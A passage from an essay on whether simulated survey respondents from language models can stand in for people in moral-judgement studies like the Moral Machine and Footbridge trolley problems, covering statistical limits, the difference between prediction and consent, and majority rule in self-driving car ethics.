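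Across thousands of different trolley problems, ρ can be fairly high, because a model can learn how most people answer each one. But if the researcher wants to know how many Germans would push the man in Footbridge, every case is the same dilemma, and the model has to predict which Germans would push him. Age, income and religion explain little about people's Moral Machine choices, and if the same is true of Footbridge, ρ will be close to zero. Thousands of simulated Germans would then add almost no information to the answers of the 200 real Germans.

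Comparing countries also requires a human sample in each, because subtracting the same 8 points everywhere would leave the model's estimated differences between countries unchanged. With 200 people in each of two countries and 24% disagreement, the margin of error on the difference is almost ten points, which is as large as the whole range of national rates for sparing the young. The correction also assumes that the people are a random sample of the country, so using volunteers like those on the Moral Machine website would bias the estimate.

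Anthis and colleagues suggest a similar use for simulation, in which researchers repeat a human study with simulated participants and analyse both sets of data together. This can reduce the number of people a large study needs, though it still needs some.

### What people judge and what they have agreed to

Even a simulation that reproduced every country's answers exactly would describe people's judgements without establishing that they are right. Kilov and colleagues compare it to a program that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions, which would also repeat their errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. Likewise, a perfect simulation of Moral Machine visitors would tend to spare executives over homeless people, but its accuracy would not justify building a car that does the same.

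Correctly predicting what someone would choose is not the same as getting their consent. A surgeon who knows that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask her, and an election still has to be held even if its result can be predicted perfectly. Wang and colleagues cite Geddes's warning that once people's choices are easy to predict, letting them decide for themselves will seem increasingly burdensome.

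Whether machines should follow majority judgements is a separate question, which arises even when the judgements come from real people. One argument for following them is that everyone who uses the roads bears some of the risk from self-driving cars and so has a claim to help set the rules. If the public has no say, the manufacturer's employees will decide. Where reasonable people disagree, there may be no expert answer to defer to, and a majority vote at least counts everyone equally. It also satisfies more people than copying a randomly chosen person would, as in the two-country example. Finally, drivers may refuse to buy cars that follow rules they reject.

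Opponents reply that majorities can be prejudiced and that individual rights exist partly to protect people from them. Germany's ethics commission rejected choosing victims by age, although people around the world prefer to spare the young. The result also depends on whose votes are pooled. Pooling the two countries in that example would impose on Country B a rule that most of its people oppose. Visitors to the Moral Machine were also answering a hypothetical question rather than voting. They heard no objections, and their answers did not decide how any real car would behave.

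Snoswell and colleagues reject the idea that such questions must have a single correct answer. Of the 69 papers they surveyed, 52 scored models against a reference answer, and only ten considered whether a verdict was reasonable. They recommend assessing whether verdicts are reasonable and consistent instead. By that standard, either answer to Footbridge might be acceptable, but a rule that favours the rich might not be, even if many people supported it.

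One way to combine these views is to exclude rules that violate rights and let the public choose among the rest. Surveys, or simulations corrected with human answers, could inform that choice, for example by showing a legislature where opinion is divided. But a simulated majority could not substitute for the public's own choice. If a regulator adopted the simulated result and people objected that nobody had asked them, proving the prediction accurate would not answer their objection.
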